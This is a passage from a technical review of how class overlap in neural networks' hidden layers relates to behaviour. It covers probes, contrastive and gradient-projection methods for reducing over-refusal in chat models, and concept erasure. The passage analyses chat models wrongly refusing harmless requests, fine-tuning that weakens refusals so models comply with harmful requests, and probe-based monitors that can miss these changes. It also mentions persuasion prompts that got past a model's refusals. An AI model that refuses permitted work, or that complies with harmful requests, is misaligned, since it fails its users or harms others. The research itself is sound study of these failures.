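If overlap between classes causes a network's mistakes, training that pulls the classes apart should reduce those mistakes. Researchers testing this need to measure both the network's behaviour and the overlap after training, because a penalty on overlap doesn't always reduce it, and Majhi's topological penalty increased it. Even when both improve, another effect of the training may have improved the behaviour.

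### Classifiers attached to hidden layers

A linear probe normally leaves the network unchanged. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2023), in *Hidden Classification Layers*, turned it into a training method by letting its errors change the network's weights too. They attach a linear classifier to each hidden layer and train everything together on the loss

loss = CE(output) + λ₁ CE(layer 1) + λ₂ CE(layer 2) + …

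CE is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the correct class. It is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 for 0.9. The λ values set how much each attached classifier counts, and setting them all to zero gives ordinary training. The loss of the classifier on layer 3 depends only on its own weights and those of layers 1 to 3. Reducing this loss therefore pushes these layers towards hidden states that flat boundaries can separate.

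Test accuracy rose in all 13 comparisons on standard image datasets, usually by more when the original network was weak. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 66.2% to 71.5% for LeNet-5, a small network from 1998, and from 86.3% to 89.0% for an 18-layer residual network. When the training images were randomly cropped and flipped, the residual network gained only 0.2 points, from 94.4% to 94.6%. The attached classifiers may therefore have helped mainly by limiting overfitting, as cropping and flipping do. The search for good λ values also gave the modified networks more chances to score well.

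Apicella and colleagues used the generalized discrimination value (GDV) to measure class separation after training. The GDV improved in almost all cases, but mainly in the last layers. It changed little in the early layers, although the loss included their classifiers too. Since the GDV doesn't measure linear separability, the classes in the early layers may have become more linearly separable without much change in the GDV. The accuracy of the attached classifiers would be a more direct measure.

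Another possible explanation for the higher accuracy, which doesn't involve separation, is that the early layers learned better features. An attached classifier gives these layers a direct error signal, whereas in ordinary training the signal reaches them only through all the later layers.

### Better accuracy with more overlap

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, improved accuracy by doing the opposite, mixing the classes in the hidden layers. Their measure of mixing imagines that each point picks another point as its neighbour, with closer points more likely. The probability that point i picks a neighbour of its own class is

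pᵢ = Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T)

where the upper sum includes only the other points j of the same class and the lower sum includes all other points k. The soft nearest neighbour loss is the average of −log pᵢ. The temperature T determines how much distant points matter, and Frosst and colleagues use the T that gives the lowest loss.

Suppose a point has one neighbour of its own class at a squared distance of 1 and one of another class at a squared distance of 2. With T = 1, p is 0.37/(0.37 + 0.14), or about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If both neighbours were equally far away, the loss would be 0.69. The loss can be low even when a class forms several separate clusters or when no flat cut can separate the classes, as with the marble inside the hollow ball.

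Minimising this loss pulls classes apart. Frosst and colleagues kept the cross-entropy loss to train the network to classify correctly, but gave this loss a negative weight in the hidden layers to encourage the classes to mix there. Average test accuracy rose from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST, from 90.25% to 91.06% on a similar set of clothing images, and from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 gain is tiny, although the averages are over 100 runs. The averages given for a fourth dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), must be wrong because they are higher than the best runs.

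An automatic search over 64 training runs supported the choice of sign. The search allowed positive or negative values for the weight and selected large negative ones.

Networks also mix classes to some extent in ordinary training. In the last block of a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, mixing fell sharply at first, then rose again in every layer except the final one. Frosst and colleagues suggest that these layers learn features that several classes share. Such features are less useful in a network that groups images only by class, and that network may handle unusual images worse. Consistent with this, training networks to mix classes made unfamiliar inputs easier to recognise. CIFAR-10 photographs formed a separate cluster in the output scores of a network trained this way on house numbers, but lay among the house numbers when the network was trained ordinarily.

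These results need not contradict those of Apicella and colleagues, because the two losses concern different properties. In the two stacked sheets of paper, a point's nearest neighbour may lie on the other sheet even though a flat cut separates the sheets perfectly. A network can therefore become easier to probe while its classes become more mixed by the nearest-neighbour measure. Both methods also helped networks that had little other protection against overfitting. Neither study shows that less overlap in the hidden layers is better in general.

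Greater class separation can also make features less useful outside the training task. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared losses for training image classifiers on ImageNet. Networks with more class separation in the last hidden layer were more accurate on ImageNet, but their fixed features worked less well for other tasks. A chat model has to do many things besides recognising harmful requests, so a similar trade-off could matter for it.

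### Penalising a direction shared with a shortcut

Training can also target the overlap between two properties of the same input. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained two models of about a billion parameters to classify sentences as positive or negative. In 99% of the training examples, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case, so a model could do well using letter case alone. For a second shortcut, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". For a third, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and training pairs that shared many words usually had the answer "yes".

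Singh fits one probe for the task and one for the shortcut, and defines their entanglement as

entanglement = |cos(w_task, w_shortcut)|

A penalty with a weight of 0.1 then discourages the last layer's scores along the two directions from varying together. The training procedure refits the probes every ten steps because the directions change during training.

| Shortcut | Model | Accuracy without the shortcut, ordinary training | With the penalty |
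|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama 3.2 1B | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capital letters | Gemma 3 1B | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Shared words | Llama 3.2 1B | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Shared words | Gemma 3 1B | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| Speaker label | Llama 3.2 1B | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Speaker label | Gemma 3 1B | 88.2% | 88.0% |

For capital letters, the penalty lowered entanglement from 0.28 to 0.07 in Llama and from 0.23 to 0.05 in Gemma, so geometry and behaviour both improved after training. For the speaker label, entanglement was already below 0.01 and the penalty had no benefit, even though a probe could decode the label almost perfectly. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with the task's direction, and that being decodable is not enough to make it harmful.

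This would be good evidence for a link between geometry and behaviour, but the results need replication. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points and both losses are exactly 0.2 points, which would be a strange coincidence in six separate experiments. The main results come from a single random seed, and the plots for other seeds are labelled "illustrative". The plots of entanglement during training show values of roughly 0.1 for both the speaker label and shared words, which doesn't fit the explanation for why the penalty helped in only one of these cases.

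The design also allows other explanations. The method refits its probes on a balanced pool of labelled examples in which the shortcut doesn't predict the answer. Ordinary training has no such pool, and adding those examples to the training data might have helped too. The method also measures entanglement as the ordinary cosine between probe weights, which can be low even when two probes give nearly the same scores.

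### Contrastive losses and DCR

Contrastive losses work on pairs of hidden states. They pull states of the same class together and push states of different classes apart. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one called Circle loss to reduce over-refusal. Let s be the cosine similarity between the hidden states of two prompts. With a margin m of 0.25, the target for prompts of different classes is a similarity below 0.25, and the target for prompts of the same class is one above 0.75. For each prompt, the loss is

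loss = log(1 + A × B)

A = Σ exp(γ a (s − m)), over prompts of the other class

B = Σ exp(γ b (1 − m − s)), over prompts of the same class

where a and b measure how far a pair is from its target and are zero once it has reached the target. The scale γ is 16.

Suppose the question about killing a Python process has a similarity of 0.9 to the question about killing a person, and the only other prompt is a harmless one that already meets its target. Then a is 0.65, A is exp(16 × 0.65²) and B is 1, so the loss is 6.8. The loss falls to 1.3 if training lowers the similarity to 0.5, and to 0.69 if the similarity reaches 0.25, at which point training stops pushing the pair apart. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the hidden states, so a network can't lower the loss by enlarging them.

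Lu and colleagues call their method discernment via contrastive refinement (DCR). It adds a short stage before a language model's safety training, usually two or three passes through 250 safe XSTest prompts and 500 harmful prompts. The loss applies at a middle layer, and the later layers stay fixed. Safety training then proceeds as usual, with 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals.

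They separate the prompts first because of how models learn to refuse. During safety training, the model refused harmful prompts more often, and it also refused more of the harmless prompts that sound risky. How much a training step on one prompt changes the model's output for another depends on how similar the two prompts' gradients are. A gradient lists how much the loss changes with each of the model's weights. If the two questions about killing have similar gradients, teaching the model to refuse one also teaches it to refuse the other.

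The loss acts on hidden states, however, and not on gradients. Lu and colleagues' proof that making hidden states less similar also lowers an upper limit on gradient similarity contains an error. It shows that gradient similarity is at most some quantity, and that hidden-state similarity is also at most that quantity, apart from constants and small corrections. It then concludes that gradient similarity is at most hidden-state similarity, which doesn't follow because either of two numbers below the same limit can be the larger one.

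The evidence for the link is therefore a measurement of gradient similarity. After the contrastive stage, the similarity between harmful and risky-sounding prompts fell substantially, while other similarities changed only slightly. But the measurement covers only 25 prompts of each kind, and the 25 risky-sounding ones come from the XSTest prompts that the contrastive stage trained on. Lu and colleagues don't report how far apart the hidden states were after DCR.

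The effects on behaviour are clearer. The table below shows the share of harmless but risky-sounding OR-Bench prompts that each model answered, and the share of its responses to harmful prompts that were safe. The "extra prompts" column gives results for ordinary safety training with the XSTest prompts added to the training data.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered: ordinary | Extra prompts | DCR | Safe responses: ordinary | DCR |
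|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

Adding the XSTest prompts to ordinary training helped only one of the three models on OR-Bench. Similarly, training on the prompts that RASS selected by their hidden states barely reduced refusals. DCR had a much larger effect with the same XSTest prompts, so the result depends on how the training uses them. The paper reports 83% for the smallest model in one place and 93% in another under the same settings, but the lower figure also appears in a check with several judges.

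An AI judge preferred the DCR model's answers to the ordinarily trained model's in 51.8% of comparisons for the smallest model, but in only 45.8% and 46.0% for the two larger ones. When Lu and colleagues trained the smallest model for five passes instead of three, it answered more harmless prompts on most benchmarks, but its preference rate fell to 44.3%. Pushing the classes further apart can therefore make a model less useful in other ways, as one would expect from Kornblith and colleagues' results.

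### Overlap in the deeper layers of Llama 2

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, combined a contrastive loss with a method that acts directly on gradients. They first measured where the classes overlap in Llama-2-7B-Chat. At each of eight layers, they fitted a logistic regression probe with an L2 penalty to separate 200 harmful prompts from 200 harmless prompts of a kind that models often refuse. They tested each probe with five-fold cross-validation. The separation ratio in the table is the Fisher ratio for whole clouds.

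| Layer | Probe AUROC | Separation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.612 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 0.684 | 0.087 |
| 9 | 0.761 | 0.219 |
| 13 | 0.858 | 0.357 |
| 17 | 0.737 | 0.311 |
| 21 | 0.716 | 0.288 |
| 25 | 0.686 | 0.259 |
| 29 | 0.678 | 0.207 |

Both measures peak at layer 13 and then fall. The drop in AUROC is much larger than the margins of error, which are about 0.02 at layers 13 and 29. But each probe had only 320 training prompts for 4,096 coordinates, so a larger training set might recover more of the difference in deep layers. The choice of prompts matters too, since Maskey and colleagues' probe for a similar comparison was almost perfect from the first layer.

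Chen and colleagues suggest that the reduced separation makes it harder for the model to maintain a boundary between the classes. It is also plausible that the model's refusals reduce the separation. The last layers prepare the answer, so the hidden states for both kinds of prompt may become more alike there if the model is about to refuse both. Before any further training, this model refused nearly three quarters of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, one of the two sources of risky-sounding prompts in the analysis. Training can help to decide between these explanations, but only if researchers measure the separation again afterwards.

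### How GOAL changes hidden states and gradients

The method, GOAL (gradient orthogonalization with contrastive learning), fine-tunes a chat model on 500 prompts: 200 harmful ones paired with refusals, and 300 harmless ones paired with helpful answers. Of the harmless prompts, 200 are plainly harmless and 100 sound risky. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the method changes only layers 12 to 22.

The contrastive part is a variant of Circle loss with the same margin as DCR's and a larger scale, 80. It compares the last token's hidden state in the final layer with up to 64 stored states from each class. Unlike DCR's version, it keeps pushing pairs for a while after they reach their targets. It applies during fine-tuning rather than in a separate stage beforehand.

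The other part, gradient projection, doesn't try to separate hidden states at all. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for each harmful training prompt paired with its refusal.
2. Find the ten directions that together contain the most of these gradients' squared length. Write V for the matrix with these directions as its columns, and P = VVᵀ for the projection onto them.
3. For each risky-sounding harmless prompt, replace the gradient g for its helpful answer by g − Pg.
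4. Leave the gradients of the other prompts unchanged, average all of them and take a training step.

In two dimensions, suppose the refusal gradients all point along the first coordinate and a harmless prompt has the gradient (3, 4). The projection turns it into (0, 4). With a small learning rate η, a step against the original gradient would lower the loss on the helpful answer by about 25η, but a step against the projected gradient lowers it by about 16η.

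Chen and colleagues argue for removing part of the signal for a helpful answer because a step along the refusal directions that makes the helpful answer more likely can make a refusal of the same prompt more likely still. In the example, suppose that the gradient for a refusal of this prompt has a first coordinate of 3.6. A step along the first coordinate raises the log probability of the helpful answer by 3η × 3 = 9η and that of the refusal by 3η × 3.6 = 10.8η, so the balance shifts towards refusal by 1.8η, and the projection removes this shift.

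Chen and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the refusal gained more than the helpful answer for about 70% of held-out prompts, though typically by a factor of only 1.12. The effect on the model's preferences was also small. They measured the log probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer, averaged over prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this difference from 0.215 to −0.093, and projection lowered it further, to −0.118.

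Much of the concentration of refusal gradients in a few directions comes from the repetitive wording of refusals, and the rest depends on the prompts. Ten directions contained 78% of the gradients' squared length when harmful prompts were paired with refusals, 57% when harmless prompts were paired with the same refusals, and 29% when those harmless prompts were paired with helpful answers.

### Which part of GOAL reduces refusals

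To compare the two parts, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with each one alone and with both together. The figures are the percentages of risky-sounding but harmless prompts that the model answered. The training data included other prompts from the first three benchmarks but none from the last two.

| Training | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | PHTest | OKTest | CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
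| None beyond the original | 80.0 | 26.5 | 55.0 | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.8 | 66.0 | 91.0 | 92.3 | 88.1 |
| Contrastive loss only | 90.7 | 69.0 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 88.4 |
| Gradient projection only | 92.0 | 72.0 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 88.9 |
| Both | 95.1 | 77.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 90.2 |

At least 95% of responses to harmful prompts were safe in every version. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers raised compliance on OR-Bench-Hard by 40 points, and GOAL added another 11 points.

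The contrastive loss, the only part designed to reduce overlap, did little by itself. Its gain on XSTest was two of the 225 prompts, and it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on PHTest. Projection alone also did slightly worse on PHTest but helped more on XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. Across the three models Chen and colleagues used for this comparison, projection alone beat the contrastive loss alone in 14 of 15 results, although sometimes by a very small margin.

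On OR-Bench-Hard, the two parts together gained 11.0 points, more than the 8.8 points that their separate gains add up to. Adding the contrastive loss to projection raised compliance by 5.0 points, so separating the hidden states may help once the gradients no longer favour refusal. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that each part fixes a different problem.

The full GOAL method clearly outperformed ordinary fine-tuning. Over five random seeds, its compliance on OR-Bench-Hard averaged 76.4%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of under one point for each. Human raters compared the two methods' answers to 200 prompts. They judged 10.0% of GOAL's answers to be unwarranted refusals, compared with 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, and found GOAL's answers more helpful.

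The comparison between the parts is less certain, partly because of an odd result in a control experiment. Chen and colleagues projected out ten random directions instead of the refusal directions, and compliance fell from 89.8% to 84.9% on XSTest and from 66.0% to 59.7% on OR-Bench-Hard. They take this as evidence that the choice of directions matters. But GOAL trains more than a million weights, and ten random directions in so many dimensions contain almost none of any gradient, so removing them should have changed almost nothing. Whatever caused these drops of 5 and 6 points could also have affected the single-part versions, whose differences from ordinary fine-tuning are no larger.

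Chen and colleagues also tried training different layers with the full method. Training layers 14 to 24, where the classes overlap more, gave 84.0% on XSTest and 62.4% on OR-Bench-Hard, which is worse than ordinary fine-tuning of layers 12 to 22. Training only layer 13, where the classes are most separate, gave 78.7% and 53.4%. Training all layers did about as well as training layers 12 to 22. If overlap in deep layers caused the refusals, training those layers should have worked well, so these results don't support that explanation. They don't rule out a role for overlap, though, because the best place to intervene may not be where the problem is visible.

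The benefit of a contrastive loss also seems to depend on the model and on when researchers apply it. Chen and colleagues retrained DCR with their own risky-sounding prompts. DCR reached 73.0% on OR-Bench-Hard with Llama-2-7B-Chat, more than GOAL's contrastive loss alone. With Gemma-7B-it, DCR reached 72.0% on XSTest, compared with 80.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Both models had already had safety training, but Lu and colleagues designed DCR for use before safety training.

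Newer models have less room to improve. Qwen3-8B answered 96.0% of XSTest prompts and 84.4% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts before any extra training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised these figures to 96.9% and 86.0%, while GOAL raised them to 98.7% and 86.1%.

### Separation after training

The layer measurements all describe Llama-2-7B-Chat before GOAL. For the trained model, Chen and colleagues provide only two-dimensional plots of the hidden states' leading principal components. In these plots, harmful and risky-sounding prompts look more clearly separated in the middle and late layers than before. Because such plots can be misleading, Chen and colleagues used probes to check the plots of the original model, but they report no AUROC or separation ratio for the trained one. They provide neither plots nor these measurements for the versions that use only one part of GOAL.

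Without these numbers, the experiment can't show whether class separation contributed to the drop in refusals. The contrastive loss alone may have separated the classes well with little effect on behaviour, or it may have failed to separate them. Projection may have reduced refusals without reducing the overlap, or it may have separated the classes as a side effect.

Researchers could run the missing test by fitting new probes to each of the four fine-tuned versions, on the same held-out prompts and layers as before, and comparing the probe results with the refusal rates. This would take little compute, since fine-tuning takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor. If projection alone reduced refusals without increasing separation, then models wouldn't need more separation to refuse less. More separation wouldn't be enough to reduce refusals if the contrastive loss alone greatly increased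 it but refusals hardly changed.

Comparing individual prompts would be even more informative. If separation matters, the prompts that a model begins to answer should be the ones whose hidden states moved furthest from those of the harmful prompts. The comparison would have to use a layer before the model's response is determined, since in the last layers a hidden state could move simply because the model now answers the prompt.

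## What happens to behaviour when the model or the probed direction is changed

To test whether class separation and behaviour change together, researchers have to alter a network and then measure both. Chen and colleagues measured refusals after training with GOAL, but not how well the trained model's hidden states separated the classes. Cao and colleagues measured both in 138 fine-tuned chat models. Other researchers leave a network's weights alone and edit its hidden states, removing a direction to see whether a behaviour disappears or adding one to see whether it appears.

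### 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models

Training a chat model further on ordinary, harmless data can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Cao and colleagues studied this in eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained versions of each model on several harmless datasets and repeated every run with three random seeds. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, and as kept otherwise. Refusal weakened in 84 of the 138 versions.

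One study fitted probes for harmfulness on each original model, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. The study's main measure, retention, is the probe's d' on a fine-tuned version divided by its d' on the original model. A retention of 1 means the probe separates harmful from harmless requests as well on the fine-tuned version as on the original.

Versions that differ only in their random seed tend to behave alike, so the 138 versions provide less evidence than 138 unrelated models would. But the different seeds also make it possible to compare versions that share a model and dataset. For four combinations of model and dataset, refusal weakened with some seeds and not with others. In all four, the versions with weakened refusal had lower retention at the chat template's last token.

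### Frozen and refit probes

A frozen probe shows whether the original direction still separates the classes. A refit probe shows whether any direction in the fine-tuned model does.

Suppose two classes form round clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their means are 4 apart along a coordinate x, so a probe on x has a d' of 4. After fine-tuning, the means differ by 1.5 along x and by 2.2 along another coordinate, y. The frozen probe still uses only x, so its d' falls to 1.5 and its retention is 0.38. A refit probe can use the full distance between the new means, √(1.5² + 2.2²) = 2.66, so its retention is 0.67. Both retentions match the medians that Cao and colleagues found at the template's last token in versions with weakened refusal.

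An operator who fitted a monitor before fine-tuning needs the result from the frozen probe, because the monitor still uses only the old direction. With only a refitted probe, the operator could miss the change, since refitting adjusts the direction to match how the classes differ after fine-tuning.

### Separation at the two token positions

At the request's last token, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, and AUROC was at least 0.9987. Retention was practically unrelated to the rise in harmful compliance (rank correlation 0.16). The most compliant version answered 92% of harmful requests, up from 24% before fine-tuning, and its retention was 1.03.

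In versions with weakened refusal, a request's hidden state at this position typically shifted by about half the distance between the original class means, and in the most extreme version by one and a half times that distance. But the shifts left the separation along the probe's direction almost unchanged.

At the chat template's last token, median retention was 0.38 in versions where refusal had weakened and 0.87 in those where it had not. The rank correlation between retention and the rise in compliance was −0.87 across all versions and between −0.93 and −0.69 within single models. The representations of harmful requests moved towards the harmless average, while those of harmless requests stayed where they were. AUROC still never fell below 0.981.

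Retention can rank the versions of one model by how much their refusals weakened, but it can't be converted into a compliance rate. Versions of Qwen3-32B whose compliance had risen by 11 to 20 points kept between 0.57 and 0.76 of the original separation. Five versions of Gemma-3-12B kept only 0.42 to 0.50, although their compliance had risen by at most 8 points.

### Checks on the probe and the requests

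Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement with other probes and other requests. The table gives median retention first for versions with weakened refusal, then for versions that kept refusal.

| Check | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03, 1.01 | 0.38, 0.87 |
| Refit linear probe | 1.03, 1.02 | 0.67, 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02, 1.01 | 0.51, 0.90 |
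| Pairs of requests with equal length | 1.02, 1.01 | 0.41, 0.87 |
| XSTest prompts | 0.96, 0.99 | 0.80, 0.96 |
| Requests from new sources | 0.84, 0.94 | 0.46, 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.72 |

The nonlinear probe, a small neural network, also lost separation at the template's last token, so a curved boundary would not have avoided the problem. Matching harmful and harmless requests by word count changed little, which rules out length as the explanation.

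The last row controls for general disruption, using a probe that detects whether a request is longer than the median for its class, a property unrelated to harm. This probe also lost separation at the template's last token, even in versions that kept refusing. Some change is expected there, because fine-tuning trains a model on answers and the model computes the first token of its answer at that position. Some of the harmfulness probe's loss is therefore probably not specific to harmfulness. But the length probe's retention differed by only 0.14 between the two groups of versions, compared with 0.49 for the harmfulness probe. In all eight models, harmfulness retention was lower in every version with weakened refusal than in any version without it. The same was true of length retention in only two models.

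The finding applies less well to the borderline prompts in XSTest, where the safe ones sound risky too. On these prompts, retention at the template's last token fell only to 0.80, and in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B it was slightly higher in versions with weakened refusal than in the others. The close link between separation and compliance may therefore depend on comparing plainly harmful requests with plainly harmless ones.

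Even before fine-tuning, the probes were less accurate on requests from new sources. On the original models, AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.96 when the harmless requests were ordinary ones, and between 0.67 and 0.93 when they came from OR-Bench-Hard. The near-perfect separation in the main experiment is therefore partly due to differences between the collections. After fine-tuning, separation at the request's last token fell somewhat on the new sources, so it was unchanged only for requests like those used to fit the probes.

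### Which harmful requests a model answers

Cao and colleagues also compared individual harmful requests within each fine-tuned version. Scores at the template's last token distinguished the requests that the version answered from those it refused, with a median AUROC of 0.70 to 0.96 depending on the model. The same requests' scores in the original model did so with an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.68. A request's score before fine-tuning therefore poorly predicted whether the model would later answer it, and most of the requests that were answered had not been borderline in the original model.

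On a scale where 0 is the original average for harmless requests and 1 is the average for harmful ones, the median position at the template's last token was 0.39 for harmful requests that were answered and 0.62 for those that were refused. At the request's last token, the answered requests were still at 0.95. Requests with lower positions at the template's last token tended to be answered, but there were exceptions. One request fell to 0.30 in a fine-tuned Llama model, which still declined it with a warning.

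In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, the separation changed before most of the behaviour did. An eighth of the way through training, median retention at the template's last token had dropped to 0.50, close to its final 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This order doesn't prove that the loss of separation caused the compliance. A model's answer switches from refusal to compliance only when the tendency to comply becomes stronger than the tendency to refuse, so a steady shift in one underlying tendency would appear in the probe's scores first.

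Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. At the template's last token, the probe may be measuring the model's upcoming behaviour, because the hidden state there has to lead to "I can't" for one request and to the first line of an answer for another. Seven of the eight original models complied with less than 8% of harmful requests, so a probe trained to detect harmful requests could succeed by detecting upcoming refusals.

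### Harmfulness and refusal as separate properties

Zhao and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the difference between the two positions. They sorted requests by harmfulness and by whether the model refused them. The harmful requests the model refused and the harmless ones it answered formed two reference clusters. They then checked which cluster was closer to the requests the model had handled wrongly.

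Harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to refused harmful requests at the request's last token, but closer to answered harmless ones at the end of the template. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern, as described earlier. The hidden states thus grouped by harmfulness at the first position and by the model's response at the second. If this also holds for the models that Cao and colleagues studied, fine-tuning that changes only the response should change the hidden states only at the second position, as they found.

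Clusters show only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also used steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden states while the model runs. They steered along the harmfulness direction, which runs from the average hidden state of harmless requests to that of harmful ones, taken at the request's last token. This made models refuse harmless requests, but a direction that only triggers refusals could also do that. They therefore asked the model whether a request, such as one for help with making a cake, could cause harm, and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas a direction that only triggers refusals should have left it unchanged.

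Researchers have also found refusal directions, which are almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction in Llama 2. Steering the model along them tends to make it use words of refusal without changing its answer about harm. However, the unchanged "No" is weaker evidence than the switch to "Certainly", because "No" is itself a word of refusal.

Cao and colleagues looked for the same distinction in their original models, using requests from new sources:

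| Requests | Flagged at the request's last token | Flagged at the template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 27–51% | 97–99% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 1–6% | 47–83% |

They concluded that the first probe stays closer to a request's content and the second to the model's inclination to refuse. But the first probe also missed 49% to 73% of the harmful requests, depending on the model, so its threshold may have been stricter for new data. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the middle of each range gives a d' of about 1.5 at the request's last token and 1.7 at the template's, which suggests that the two probes separate these groups about equally well. Zhao and colleagues' clusters and steering experiments are better evidence for the distinction.

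The distinction between harmfulness and refusal could be useful for monitoring. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies requests by how harmful the model's hidden states represent them to be, regardless of whether the model refuses. The detector was 75% accurate on prompts that had used persuasion to get past a Qwen2 model's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

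### Erasing a property and measuring the damage

To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers can erase the property from the hidden states and see whether behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with grammatical properties in BERT's last layer:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses.
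3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does no better than always guessing the most common class.
4. Measure how much worse BERT has become at predicting words, and compare this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly before any erasure. The figure is high because the word to predict was part of the input. After Elazar and colleagues erased information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's representations, accuracy dropped to 61.9%. Removing random directions instead lowered it to 89.7%.

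The result for phrase boundaries was very different. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet erasing this information slightly raised word prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%, so the probe had detected information that the final prediction step did not depend on. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, which is how BERT is normally trained, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about 1 point. How much a network uses a property therefore depends on the task as well as the layer.

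Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing the property harmed the model's performance. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a successful probe doesn't imply that the model uses the property.

### More precise erasure

Repeated erasure can remove far more than the intended property. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions from 768-dimensional hidden states to erase grammatical roles such as subject and object.

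The earlier two-dimensional example shows why one round is often not enough. The class means differ by 2 along x, and Fisher's direction is (1, −0.8). Removing Fisher's direction leaves the means 1.25 apart, and a new probe on what remains still has a d' of 0.94. If we remove x instead, only y is left, and its mean is the same in both classes, so a fitted probe cannot use it to separate them. The best direction for detecting a class is therefore not necessarily the one to remove to erase it.

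Mean projection removes the directions of the differences between class means, one per class. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that also makes the class means equal, so that no linear probe can improve on a constant guess. Of all the changes to the hidden states that achieve this, it makes the one with the smallest average squared size. For two classes, LEACE moves each hidden state along the line joining the means, by an amount that depends on its score along Fisher's direction. In the example, it replaces x with 0.8y plus a constant. This preserves the part of x that y predicts, such as the effect of a request's length. With classes of equal size, the average squared change is 1.36, compared with 2 for setting x to its average.

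Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the original experiments with all three methods. BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly before erasure, and the table shows the percentage after each kind of erasure.

| Property | Repeated erasure | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | LEACE |
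|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical roles | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

With repeated erasure, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses those two properties. The more precise methods had much smaller effects but gave better evidence that BERT uses the properties they removed. Removing the same number of random directions as these methods left accuracy at about 94%. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct grammatical labels back to the model, accuracy recovered to about 97%, which suggests that the missing labels had caused most of the drop.

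Erasing a few random directions is still a weak control, because they contain very little of the variation in the hidden states, whereas differences between parts of speech may account for a lot of it. Erasing an unrelated property that accounts for a similar share of the variance would be a harder test.

### Where and how a network uses a property

The layer where a probe works best can differ from the layer where erasure does the most damage. *LEACE* erased parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time. Word prediction changed only mildly up to layer 8 and dropped most at layer 11, but probes for parts of speech do best in earlier layers. Teams that choose a layer by probe accuracy, as most do, may therefore intervene at the wrong one.

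*LEACE* also reports how erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of larger language models affects their prediction error, measured in bits per byte of text. For LLaMA 7B, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while random erasure left it at 0.69, so the model clearly depended on the erased directions. For Pythia 12B, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 achieved by using word frequencies alone. Losing only part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model worse than that, so the erasure probably disrupted something else too.

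A behaviour that survives linear erasure could still depend on the erased property. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that nonlinear classifiers can often recover a property after linear methods have erased it. In the example with harmful requests at −2 and 2 and harmless ones at 0, the class means already coincide, so linear erasure would change nothing, and a later layer could still separate the classes with a ReLU.

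### Directions that detect and steer but fail an ablation test

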